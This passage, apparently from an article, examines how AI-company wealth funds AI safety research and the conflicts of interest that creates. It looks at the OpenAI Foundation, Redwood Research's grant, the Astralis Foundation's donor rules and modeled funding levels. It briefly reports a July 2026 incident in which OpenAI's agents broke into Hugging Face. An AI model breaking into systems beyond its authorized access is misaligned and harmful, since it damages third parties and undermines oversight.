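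The OpenAI Foundation has especially close ties to the company it partly owns. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. He may know better than an outsider which research is useful, but he will also help decide whether to fund people who examine OpenAI's products.

Companies can also set conditions that suit their business. Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, has promised $5 million for safety research. Its fund accepts small start-ups only if they "do not sell AI training data", which excludes some possible competitors.

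TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if future grants like Redwood Research's come from AI shares, a fall in share prices will reduce the money for independent investigations when they are most needed. Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Redwood later helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Its chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

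That isn't yet true of Redwood's grant, because most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argues that philanthropy can act faster than government and AI laboratories shouldn't be left to regulate themselves.

TNW's argument also conflicts with Tallinn's view that AI shares provide the most money when safety work needs it most. Which view is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI progress stalls, the need for safety work may shrink along with the money, but if a serious accident frightens investors, the need may grow as the money shrinks.

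A fall in the companies' value might not affect grants immediately. If both companies lost half their value, the modeled funding would still be $3.42 billion a year, more than the field is projected to be able to use before 2032. But this protection depends on donors being able to sell their shares and set the money aside. Selling early and diversifying would reduce both donors' financial risk and their stake in one laboratory's success.

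Some funders try to limit conflicts of interest more directly. By default, Coefficient gives away the shares it receives from investments in AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. It also says no single donor dominates.

Astralis's rule depends on where donors work rather than how they made their money. As Manifund describes it, the rule wouldn't exclude an outside investor who holds Anthropic shares. It does exclude Anthropic's founders, who provide 54% of the safety money in PierreChuzeville's main scenario. Astralis could still raise more than $60 million in the first part of 2026, but the rule will mean giving up more money if AI wealth grows as the model projects.

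An organisation that investigates AI laboratories could instead limit how much of its income comes from AI wealth. If the limit were a third, losing half of that money would cut its budget by about 17%, so it could publish an unwelcome finding without risking most of its staff's jobs.
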